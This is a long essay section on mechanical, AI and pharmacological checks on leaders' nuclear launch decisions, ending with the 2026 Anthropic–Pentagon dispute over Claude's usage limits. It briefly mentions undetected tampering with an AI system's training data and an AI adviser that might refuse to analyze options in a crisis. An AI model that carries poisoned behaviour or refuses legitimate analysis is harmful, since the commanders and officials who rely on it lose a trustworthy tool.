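### A machine that only stops launches

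Most of this debate becomes irrelevant if the machine doesn't read minds. It could instead be part of the system that carries a president's orders to the nuclear forces, with the power only to delay or refuse an order to launch. Young's puzzle about intentions and the objection about privacy would both disappear, because the machine would stop a message and leave the president's mind alone. A president who ordered an unjustified attack would still be to blame for the decision if the machine blocked it, so nobody would need to settle whether Frankfurt was right. People also don't need the chance to start a nuclear war in order to learn from it.

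The problem raised by the cancelled passport remains, and it is bigger here. The law gives the president launch authority, and allies and voters make plans that depend on it. If engineers secretly installed the block, the president, allies and voters would all be relying on a power that no longer existed.

Announcing the machine would end the deception, but it might make presidents careless. Suppose the machine stops half of mistaken orders, but relying on it makes the president three times as likely to give one. Mistaken launches would then be one and a half times as common as with no machine. With that much carelessness, the machine would have to stop more than two-thirds of mistaken orders to reduce mistaken launches.

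Harris doubts that even a God Machine could make the moral distinctions its job requires. He imagines one that thinks for itself, concludes that the pleasures of the eye and the flesh lead people into temptation, and makes all future children blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. A launch block can avoid this danger because it doesn't have to think for itself, but someone would still have to specify which launches to stop. Harris also asks how anyone would regulate or challenge the God Machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it, although they would permanently bar the assembly from changing some of its rules.

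A machine could follow a fairly simple rule, such as blocking any launch in response to a warning unless satellites and ground radar both detected the attack. In 1983, when the radar detected nothing, this rule would have had the same effect as Petrov's judgment. It would not stop a calculated first strike, which doesn't depend on a warning. A stricter rule, blocking every launch until sensors had confirmed an attack, would in effect hold the leader to a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A determined leader might still get around it by having someone feed the machine false sensor data.

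### False alarms

In the thought experiment, the God Machine knows what everyone intends. A real detector would have to infer it, and would sometimes be wrong. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 monitored decisions is catastrophic, and that the detector catches 99 percent of those but also blocks 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. That sounds very accurate. In 10 million decisions, 100 would be catastrophic, and the machine would block 99 of them. It would also block about 10,000 of the harmless decisions. So only about 1 percent of its interventions would be right:

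*(0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098*

Catching all 100 catastrophic decisions would hardly change this. The number of false alarms matters more, because harmless decisions far outnumber catastrophic ones.

| False-alarm rate | Harmless decisions blocked, out of 10 million | Catastrophic decisions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
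| 0.01% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

The odds would be worse for a machine that monitored everyone. If each of 8 billion people made one decision a day that needed checking, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would mean 8 million wrong interventions every day. People commit about 1,200 murders a day worldwide, so even if the machine stopped them all, only about one intervention in 6,700 would prevent a murder. The machine might stop a surgeon about to make an incision, or someone fighting off an attacker. And because it changes people's minds without their noticing, nobody could discover these mistakes.

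Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that people may fear that the machine would malfunction. They answer that a God who permits the torture of children may not be trustworthy either, so believers who are comfortable with an all-knowing God have no better reason to trust him than to trust the machine. This comparison provides no information about how often the machine would malfunction.

Still, a machine can be worth having even if only 1 percent of its blocks are right, as long as the wrong ones do little harm. It would make about 100 wrong blocks for each right one, so it does more good than harm if a catastrophe is more than about 100 times as bad as a wrong block. Many companies that make DNA to order already check requests against lists of dangerous sequences. Delaying 100 harmless orders by a few days would do much less harm than filling one that would help somebody build a pandemic virus.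 The main risk is that staff who see a hundred false alarms for every real one will stop taking alarms seriously.

A machine that checked only launch orders would be right more often when it blocked one. Nobody has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, and if a president ordered one tomorrow, the chance that the order was a catastrophic mistake would be far higher than 1 in 100,000. If half of such orders were mistakes, a detector with the same error rates would be right in 99.9 percent of its blocks. But nobody could show that it had those error rates. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, an analysis from a Singapore school of international studies, notes that AI in nuclear command has little data to learn from and few benchmarks to test it against, so it may do well in simulations and fail in a real crisis.

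### What a wrong block would cost

Suppose a real attack is on its way and the president orders a launch, but the machine wrongly classifies the warning as a false alarm and delays the order for an hour. Like bad advice to wait, this could be disastrous for a country whose few missiles are all on land. It might do little additional harm to a country with submarines at sea, because launching immediately would not have stopped the missiles already in flight or saved the cities they hit.

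Even with submarines at sea, the delay could cause many deaths if the attacker was holding back a second wave. If that wave would kill 5 million people and a prompt launch would have destroyed half of it on the ground, the machine's mistake would lead to 2.5 million more deaths.

By contrast, suppose a mistaken launch would start a war that killed 100 million people. Blocking an order would then save lives on average whenever the chance that the order was a mistake was more than about 2.4 percent (2.5 ÷ 102.5), so the machine should block any order unless it was almost certainly justified. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out how an enemy would behave on learning that the country could hardly ever retaliate promptly. But it shows why a block designed only to minimize deaths in the crisis at hand would stop nearly every order.

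### Promises of human control

Governments have been promising to keep machines out of this decision. In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Chinese government's summary of the meeting made the same point.

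In Resolution 80/23 of December 2025, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not these include AI. It also urged nuclear states to adopt policies affirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the UN record, the nine states that voted against it included the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea.

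China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear state supported the resolution, although several had already accepted human control in principle. RSIS reports that the American, British and French governments objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, while Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the matter among themselves first. The American delegation also complained that another resolution, on military AI in general, could lead to a "global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Resolution 80/23 is not legally binding, and RSIS notes that governments still have to define human control.

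The newest understanding is vaguer. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their agreement on AI on CNBC the next day. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His quoted remarks don't mention nuclear weapons. Xi called for both countries to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

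On the day of that meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They made no arms-control commitments, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

Other governments have been more specific about nuclear weapons. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use them, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In early December, 75 states at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their weapons entirely under human control. None of the nine nuclear powers attended, according to ETV Bharat's Telugu report *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో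 వద్దు* (2026).

### Can a machine that only blocks break these promises?

Each of these commitments would rule out a machine that launched nuclear weapons by itself, but they differ on a machine that could only block a launch. The last column of the table assumes that nobody can override the block.

| Commitment | What it covers | Would a machine that only blocks break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use" nuclear weapons | Unclear |
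| UN resolution, main demand | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems | Yes |
| UN resolution, policy it urges on nuclear states | AI must not "autonomously initiate decisions" on use | Probably not |
| French and British policy, as the resolution quotes it | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, in Bessent's account | No major operation "launched without a human being involved" | No |
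| India, 2026 | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons | Probably not |

Whether a machine that can block a launch is compatible with Biden and Xi's statement depends on what control means. If it means that no weapon is launched unless a human decides to launch it, the machine is compatible with the statement and adds a second safeguard. If it means that humans decide whether or not to launch, a machine that blocks a president's order violates the statement, just as one that launches without an order would.

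The concerns behind the UN resolution favor the first reading. The General Assembly names accidental, unintended and unauthorized use as the dangers, and a working block would reduce all three. But people also want human control so that someone can be held to account for the decision. Officers who refuse to pass on an illegal order can explain themselves to a court or to Congress, but a machine can't, and its programmers may have written the code years before the crisis.

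Nuclear states already use machines that can prevent a launch. American weapons have locks that keep them from being armed without the right code, and some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Hardly anyone considers these locks a threat to human control, because they enforce a decision people have already made about who may use the weapon, without assessing whether using it would be wise. A rule that satellites and radar must agree goes only slightly further. But an AI system that weighed the whole situation and refused the president would be making that judgment itself, which the promises of human control seem meant to prevent.

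A machine that can only block may also make launches more likely. If the machine lets an order through, the officers who receive it may take that as confirmation that the attack is real. Automation bias would then make it harder for someone in Petrov's position to object. An enemy would also have good reason to learn how to trigger the block, and RSIS warns that tampering with an AI system's training data could go unnoticed until a crisis.

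Governments could avoid most of the conflict with human control by letting people override the machine, and who can override it matters more than the software. If the president can do so alone, the machine is in effect an AI adviser that adds a delay. If the president needs a second official, the system works like a two-person rule that applies only when the machine blocks a decision. That could stop a drunk president or a launch based on a sensor fault, with little disadvantage to a country with submarines at sea. It would not stop a calculated attack that the second official also supported. A block that nobody could override might stop that attack, but it would break the promise of human control.

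## What would rival states do if one side corrected its leaders?

A correction that makes a leader less willing to launch also changes what rivals think they can do without retaliation. Lederberg raised this problem in his 1971 letter to Clark. He had asked himself what an "ideal" biological weapon would do, and decided it would be a virus that made the enemy completely pacifist. But people would resist such an attack "to the death by every available weapon".

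This is a paradox because the virus would produce roughly the state of mind that Clark wanted for leaders, and most people think it is good to be peaceful. But they would resist becoming peaceful while their enemy did not. In The Harvard Crimson's *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (1966), the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had already predicted that armies would use non-lethal weapons together with lethal ones, so a pacified country could expect an ordinary invasion next. Since nobody would want to fight back after catching the virus, a government that saw it coming would have to use its weapons before the virus spread, so an attempt to spread peace could start a nuclear war.

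Clark wanted governments to treat their own leaders, which is not an attack. But if only one superpower did so, the military result might be much the same as that of an attack.

Lederberg's conclusion was nearly the opposite of Clark's. He wrote that drugs should abolish altruism and make people as selfish as possible, because appeals to altruism cause most of the mischief in the world. Ideally, people would also see that meeting others' needs serves their own long-term interests. He was probably half joking, but the idea has some merit. Leaders who start wars usually ask others to sacrifice themselves for a nation or a cause, and a leader who cared only about staying alive would have a strong reason to avoid a nuclear war. But such a leader would also have no selfish reason to retaliate, because firing back does not stop the missiles already on their way, so Lederberg's drug could weaken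 deterrence just as Clark's could.

### How much restraint can deterrence survive?

Suppose that an attacker gains 1 if the victim does not retaliate and loses 20 if it does. If *p* is the chance of retaliation, attacking pays on average only when

*(1 − p) × 1 − p × 20 > 0*

which means when *p* is below 1 in 21, or about 5 percent.

| Chance of retaliation | Attacker's average result | Does attacking pay? |
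|---|---|---|
| 50% | −9.5 | No |
| 10% | −1.1 | No |
| 2% | +0.58 | Yes |

If a correction lowered the chance of retaliation from 50 to 10 percent, the remaining chance would still deter this attacker. If mistaken launches became rarer in the same proportion, the correction would prevent four-fifths of them without inviting an attack. Lowering the chance of retaliation to 2 percent would make attacking worthwhile.

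These numbers are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. The threshold is the attacker's gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If retaliation would inflict a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, a 0.1 percent chance of it is enough to deter, so even the leader with a 2 percent chance of retaliating is safe. That may be more realistic for a superpower in peacetime. But a government that expects to fall unless it strikes has more to gain. With a gain of 5 and a loss of 20, the threshold rises to 20 percent, and a leader with a 10 percent chance of retaliating no longer deters an attack. A correction could therefore look harmless for decades until deterrence failed in the first serious crisis.

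An attacker acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. *Gauthier on Deterrence* describes deterrence as an attempt to make an attack less likely by raising that estimate. *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war*, from the research organization Rethink Priorities, argues that leaders who believe a rival's forces are vulnerable are more likely to strike first, even if they are mistaken. The same could happen with a drug. Suppose it lowers the chance of retaliation to 10 percent, but the rival thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it has removed the leader's will to retaliate altogether. The rival then estimates the chance of retaliation at 4 percent (0.4 × 10), and attacking seems worthwhile.

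A correction therefore does not weaken deterrence if the rival never learns about it. A president who secretly took the drug would be bluffing, and the bluff might work for years. But doctors, aides and officers would have to keep the secret, and a secret treatment would give other governments no reason to treat their own leaders.

### Errors and the will to retaliate

Corrections that only remove errors avoid most of this problem. If the Soviet satellites could have told sunlight from rockets in 1983, Moscow would have been no less likely to answer a real attack. A declaration by a group of Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, asks all nuclear states for two measures that don't depend on anyone becoming gentler: requiring at least two people for any decision to use nuclear force, and allowing more time to check information.

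The distinction isn't absolute, because either of the two people could refuse to answer a real attack. If each independently has a 70 percent chance of agreeing to retaliate, the chance that both agree is 49 percent. This is well below 70 percent but still far above the threshold in the first example.

Clark's drug would act on a leader's will, but some philosophers doubt that a good person could have the will to retaliate at all. Kroon (2022), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, sets out the argument. Nuclear retaliation comes only after deterrence has failed, so it does enormous harm for no useful purpose, and no truly moral person who understood this could be ready to do it. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, points out that the intention to retaliate may still be what prevents the attack. Kavka argues that a rational and morally good leader could not form this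 intention, and would have to corrupt himself deliberately to protect people. MacIntosh (2022) argues that when making a threat would serve your aims, it can be rational to change those aims first, so that carrying out the threat would serve the new ones. A president might therefore have to learn to want revenge before threatening to retaliate.

That would be moral enhancement in reverse, though most people may not need it. In *Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It*, McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017) argue that everyone is so sure a country would retaliate, even when it might gain nothing, because humans share a thirst for retaliation, despite what economists say about rational choice. If they are right, a calming drug would remove anger that helps make nuclear threats believable.

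Military officers already worry about leaders who lack the will to use nuclear weapons. In 2015 Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, said he would not use them if he became prime minister. The head of the armed forces said on television that he would worry if a prime minister held that view. Still, deterrence may not need much will. In the first example 5 percent was enough, and no rival could be sure that even the gentlest leader would do nothing after losing several cities.

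### Why each side would wait for the other

Most governments would like their rivals' leaders to be less willing to launch nuclear weapons, but would hesitate to make the same change in their own. The table gives invented scores for two states, A and B, with A's score first.

| | B's leader stays uncorrected | B's leader is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A's leader stays uncorrected | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| A's leader is corrected | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

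Whatever B does, A scores higher by leaving its own leader alone. The same is true for B, so both end up with 2 although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The score of 4 assumes A would exploit its advantage, for example by threatening B over territory. A government that only wanted to be safe might score that outcome below 3, and would then correct its leader if it were sure B was doing the same.

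Rival governments would struggle to verify that the other side's leaders were taking the drug. Clark's plan covered "all power-controlling leaders", as the Columbia University Libraries interviews record, but the open research he wanted would show governments how the drug worked, not who was taking it. A blood test might detect the drug in a president, but it could not show whether the drug was working or whether the president would skip next week's dose. Governments that hide their leaders' illnesses from their own citizens would be unlikely to let a rival's doctors take samples. Meselson saw a similar problem in 1966 with promises to use only non-lethal chemical and biological weapons. Only the country making such a promise could know whether it was being kept, because nothing could reveal a violation as seismographs reveal nuclear tests.

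Software is no easier to check. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in the Biden White House, discusses how to give substance to the American and Chinese statements on human control. Doing so would require understanding how each country's military uses AI, which both countries keep secret.

Rivals might also see a correction program as preparation for an attack. In a chapter on biological weapons in *Technology and Peace*, Lederberg (1971) asks how Americans would react if the Soviet Union announced that its biological research was now purely defensive. They might well assume nothing had changed, since "no nation labels its military establishment as a Department of Offense". A laboratory that learned how to make its own president more peaceful would also learn a good deal about how to do the same to a rival's. If a rival's leader then became unusually conciliatory,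 that leader's generals might suspect poisoning and remove him. They could have similar suspicions about an AI adviser that came from abroad or relied on foreign data.

### Three ways around the problem

Mutual adoption would give the best result if everyone complied. With nine nuclear states, however, full compliance would be unlikely even if each state were fairly reliable. If each had a 90 percent chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, the chance that all nine did would be only about 39 percent. One cheat would not necessarily ruin the agreement, but each government would know that at least one state was probably cheating.

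A shared adviser could give two rivals the same information at the same time, which might stop either from mistaking an exercise for an attack. Russia and the United States tried something similar on a small scale at the end of 1999, when their officers sat together at a base in Colorado and watched missile-warning data in case the year-2000 computer bug caused a false alarm. The two governments agreed the next year to set up a permanent center in Moscow, but it never opened.

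The officers in Colorado shared data and received no advice from a machine. A shared AI adviser would need much more information to be useful, such as how many of each side's submarines would survive an attack, which neither side wants the other to learn. Both governments would also worry that the other had tampered with it. Even without tampering, one fault could mislead both governments at the same time.

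The third approach is to choose corrections that help a state whatever its rivals do. Lederberg's chapter contains a good precedent. In November 1969, he argued that the United States would lose nothing by giving up biological weapons, because its nuclear forces already deterred a major attack. A week later, President Nixon gave them up without waiting for the Soviet Union. The Soviet government signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly expanded its program. Ken Alibek, who helped run that program, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. By Lederberg's reasoning, the American decision still made sense, because it didn't depend on whether the Soviets gave up their weapons.

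Better early warning is the most obvious correction of this kind. Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms control specialist who appears with Vaddi on ChinaTalk, expects AI to help greatly with it. A country that installed it would make both itself and its rivals safer, because a war would be less likely to begin by mistake. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by installing it first and has a reason to want the other to follow.

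But some improvements in information frighten rivals. Vaddi imagines conventional weapons that wait near an enemy's mobile missile launchers and destroy them within moments of an order. AI that helps a president see an attack coming might also help find those launchers, the danger Shanahan warned about. Better warning systems are therefore safest when they don't make it easier to disarm the other side.

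### Machines that commit leaders to escalate

A government could also use a machine to make its leader seem more dangerous. In *Delegating Destruction*, political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested how people in Britain would respond to a nuclear threat that a computer would carry out.

Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030, and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the public and then on members of Parliament.

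| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 (800 people) | Public, 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems more likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Less support for intervening | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| An accidental launch seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

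In the first sample, 20 percent strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 11 percent when it was not. The text for that sample stressed that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. When the researchers removed that sentence for the second sample, the automated threat was still more believable than the non-automated one, but automation's effect on support for intervening was no longer statistically significant.

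The MPs' answers are puzzling because they were more willing to back down from a threat they found no more believable. In the simple model above, only the estimated chance of a nuclear attack matters. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with the machine, or may have thought that retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Another possible reason is that some MPs guessed what the researchers were comparing, since each MP saw both versions.

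A government that tried this would also have to convince others that the machine existed. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) points out that states have an incentive to bluff, since a false claim could bring the benefit without the risk. A government is unlikely to prove its claim by showing an enemy the source code. The paper describes the effects as "meaningful but modest", but a 9-point change among legislators would be enough to reverse a close vote on defending an ally.

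The machine in this experiment is roughly the opposite of one that blocks launches. Both take a decision away from a leader in advance, but a leader who wants to win a confrontation may prefer the machine that makes backing down impossible. If one state made its president gentler, a rival might be even more tempted to make threats it could not back down from. The first state could respond by automating its own retaliation, so that deterrence no longer depended on its president's willingness to strike back.

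The Soviet Union built something close to that. Its Perimeter system, or Dead Hand, used sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether the leadership was still in contact. If the leaders seemed to be dead, authority passed to officers in a bunker. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019), three officers would then launch small rockets that flew across the country and triggered the remaining missiles, so people still made the final decision. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, later said that it was partly meant to calm his own side's leaders. If they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they could wait instead of launching as soon as a warning came in.

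This is the best argument for automatic retaliation, and it could apply to a corrected president as well. But removing the officers in the bunker would also remove anyone who might notice a false alarm, as Petrov did. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter the Americans. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites Dr. Strangelove's complaint in Stanley Kubrick's film that a doomsday machine is pointless if nobody knows about it.

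Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear states protect their ability to retaliate, so that fewer feel they need automation, and negotiate a binding ban on automated launch. They admit that compliance might be impossible to verify. A ban could still make automated blackmail harder, because the threat works only if the blackmailer announces the machine, and doing so would openly violate the ban.

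## Who would decide what counts as a correction?

Even if every nuclear state agreed to correct its leaders, somebody would have to decide what needed correcting. Time raised this problem in 1971 as part of its objection to Clark's drug. It argued that the leaders who most needed the drug would not volunteer, but that if the drug were compulsory, "the dispensers would become the dominators". The magazine also asked how the dispensers could tell the drive that makes someone a leader from the drive that leads to violence. In May 1940, when the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to explore peace terms and Winston Churchill wanted to fight on, doctors looking for dangerous aggression in the cabinet might well have picked Churchill.

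Andersson argues in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To* that Persson and Savulescu's premise undermines their proposal. If people are too morally flawed to cope with modern dangers, then the people writing the rules for treating everyone would be flawed too. Treating the rule-writers first wouldn't solve this, because some institution would have to supervise that treatment. And if people are good enough to run the program well, they may not need it.

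In the comments on Andersson's post, Owen Schaefer objected that this argument would also rule out moral education, since parents and teachers have flaws too. People's judgment may be good most of the time and fail only occasionally, with disastrous results. If so, they could prepare for the failures while their judgment is good, like someone who hands over the car keys before drinking. Andersson answered that education is less risky, partly because anyone can stop listening to a lecture. Schaefer seems right that flawed people can design good safeguards, such as the two-person rule for missile officers. But someone who hands over their keys is restricting only themselves, while the people running a treatment program would be restricting everyone else and might exempt themselves.

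Persson and Savulescu accept that imperfect people would have to use the treatment wisely. They reply that a program could stick to the moral core that leading religions share, such as the Golden Rule, which parents already rely on in raising children. They want democracies to carry out the program, and reject authoritarian government as a solution.

That shared core may be too small for the decisions that matter here. The Golden Rule doesn't determine whether a president should retaliate after losing a city, or how much more a president may value the country's own citizens than foreigners. Such a preference could be enough to make a president choose a first strike. Many people consider it part of a president's duty, while others would consider it the defect that most needs treatment.

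Democracy also offers less protection if the program treats the voters. Suppose 45 percent of them support it before treatment and 60 percent afterward. They may have seen that it works, or the treatment may have made them more agreeable. The government couldn't cite the second vote as approval, because it had altered the people who cast it. Clark's plan to treat only leaders largely avoids this, since the voters judging the results would be untreated.

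### Four ways to choose whom to correct

| Whom to correct | Who could refuse | Who could discover misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Anyone | Participants and outside researchers |
| Everyone, by law | Nobody, without a penalty | The public, if the government allows open research |
| Everyone, in secret | Nobody | Only the people running the program |
| Holders of certain offices | Anyone willing to give up the office | Officeholders, their opponents and the press |

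Voluntary treatment needs the least justification, because people who dislike the effects can stop. One commenter on Andersson's post suggested that the job market could persuade many reluctant people to take it. Banks, hospitals and police forces might prefer applicants who had taken a proven treatment, voters might prefer such politicians, and refusing would gradually become stigmatized. Another commenter replied that employers might reward a different trait. A company may want loyalty, or a government ideological commitment, and either could call the result moral improvement. The reply is especially convincing for nuclear forces, because a government has good reason to care whether its missile officers will obey.

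A law requiring everyone to be treated would reach people who would never volunteer, but the strongest objection is that it would give the state power over people's convictions. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions without interference, and it makes no exception for hateful ones. A drug that strengthened sympathy for strangers would presumably change some people's opinions about immigration, foreign aid and war, even if its designers didn't intend that. Parents shape their children's opinions too, but governments don't have a parent's authority over adults.

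Parker Crutchfield, an American bioethicist, argues that a compulsory program should also be secret, according to BioEdge's *Protecting the world through moral bioenhancement*. Crutchfield assumes that the treatment is safe, cost-effective and able to prevent ultimate harm. He thinks everybody needs treatment because a single person may soon be able to cause such harm. If the program were public, some people would refuse, and the government would have to pressure them with fees, exclusion from parts of society or even prison. A secret program would need no such penalties, so Crutchfield concludes that it would restrict liberty less. He also considers it more equal, since it would treat everyone alike.

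Secret treatment would spare people the penalties for refusing only because they wouldn't know there was anything to refuse. It would not be fully equal either, because the people running the program would know how to avoid the treatment. More seriously, nobody outside the program could check whether Crutchfield's conditions still held. If the treatment caused depression in one person in a thousand, a country of 300 million would have 300,000 new patients. Their doctors would not know the cause, and the officials who did would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

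A small committee of legislators could supervise the program, as such committees supervise intelligence agencies. This would provide some accountability, but much less than it does for those agencies, because voters can't vote to end a program they have never heard of. They do know that intelligence agencies exist, and can elect people who promise to restrain them.

BioEdge quotes Crutchfield as admitting that secrecy would be hard to keep, though he says this doesn't make his argument unsound. The risk of exposure still makes the program a bad idea. If 500 people had to know about it, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of revealing it, the secret would have a 61 percent chance of lasting one year and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting ten. Exposure could turn people against vaccines and tap water for a generation. If a rival government found out first, it would learn that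 a nuclear state had been pacifying its own missile crews.

### Treatment as a condition of office

The last option is closest to Clark's. *Frequently overlooked realistic moral bioenhancement interventions* (Conan, 2019), a student essay in the Journal of Medical Ethics, includes a proposal to make treatment a condition of employment for police officers and political leaders. The treatments would be a weak electric current through the scalp, lithium, and the omega-3 fatty acids found in fish oil. Cook's *Who needs ‘moral bioenhancement’ most?* quotes Conan's two main reasons: the public already holds police and politicians to a higher moral standard, and power tends to weaken the traits that make people good, so leaders may need protection from its effects.

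Conan's *Moral Enhancement* (2019), a summary of the approach, describes existing treatments as safe and modestly effective, but it is mostly about rehabilitating criminals. A supplement that makes a prisoner less likely to hit someone may not affect a president's judgment about a nuclear strike.

If a treatment worked and were required of presidents, a candidate's consent would be freer than it may sound, because nobody has a right to be president and anyone who objects can do something else. Missile officers already accept intrusive screening. A police officer with a mortgage and twenty years on the force would have much less choice if the rule were introduced mid-career, so a fair rule would apply only to new recruits.

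The stronger objection is that whoever defines the treatment also decides which candidates voters may choose. Someone who objected to the treatment for religious reasons, or who wanted to abolish the requirement, would have to undergo it before taking office. And if a sitting president stopped taking the drug, a doctor might in effect remove an elected leader by refusing to sign the certificate.

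Office-based treatment still looks like the most defensible of the four. People would know the rule before they sought power, and voters would remain untreated and could repeal it. But its advantages depend on a treatment that works and on solving the problem that rivals might see a treated president as an easy target.

### Whose values would an AI adviser have?

With an AI adviser, the dispensers are the people who train the model and write its instructions. If the developer decides what the adviser treats as reckless, an unelected company influences what the president hears. If the president's staff decide, the person who needs correcting in effect controls the correction. A developer and a government could also share control, but a 2026 dispute in the United States shows how that arrangement can break down.

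Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed about who could limit the military's use of Claude. The dispute was not about nuclear weapons. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how much control Anthropic has over Claude. The company shapes Claude's behavior through training. The commercial version also has safeguards that detect harmful use and sometimes intervene, but the version for national security agencies only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Users agree to a usage policy, but Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it on the military and can't directly see how the military uses Claude.

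In late 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company said it kept these bans because it thought current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

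At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander in chief.

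The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed mainly about who had the authority to rule out these uses, and less about the uses themselves. In February, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and not to a private company.

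I think Anthropic had a stronger claim to judge one of its two exceptions than the other. It has much of the evidence on whether Claude is reliable enough to select and attack targets, since that depends on how the model behaves. But Congress and the courts are better placed to decide how much surveillance Americans should live under, because that is a question about their rights. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which is a good argument for a new law. Until there is one, a company can still decline to sell its product for a purpose it thinks wrong.

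The best argument on the government's side concerns a different kind of reliability, which is whether a commander who has planned around an AI system can count on it to do the job. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department*, Thayer (2026) objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of an essential AI system keeps control over lawful military uses. A president would have the same concern about an adviser that might refuse to analyze some options during a crisis.

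### How the dispute has developed

The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and courts have reached opposite results on the two designations. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also wrote that the military is free to choose its suppliers, so the ruling did not give Anthropic a right to its business.

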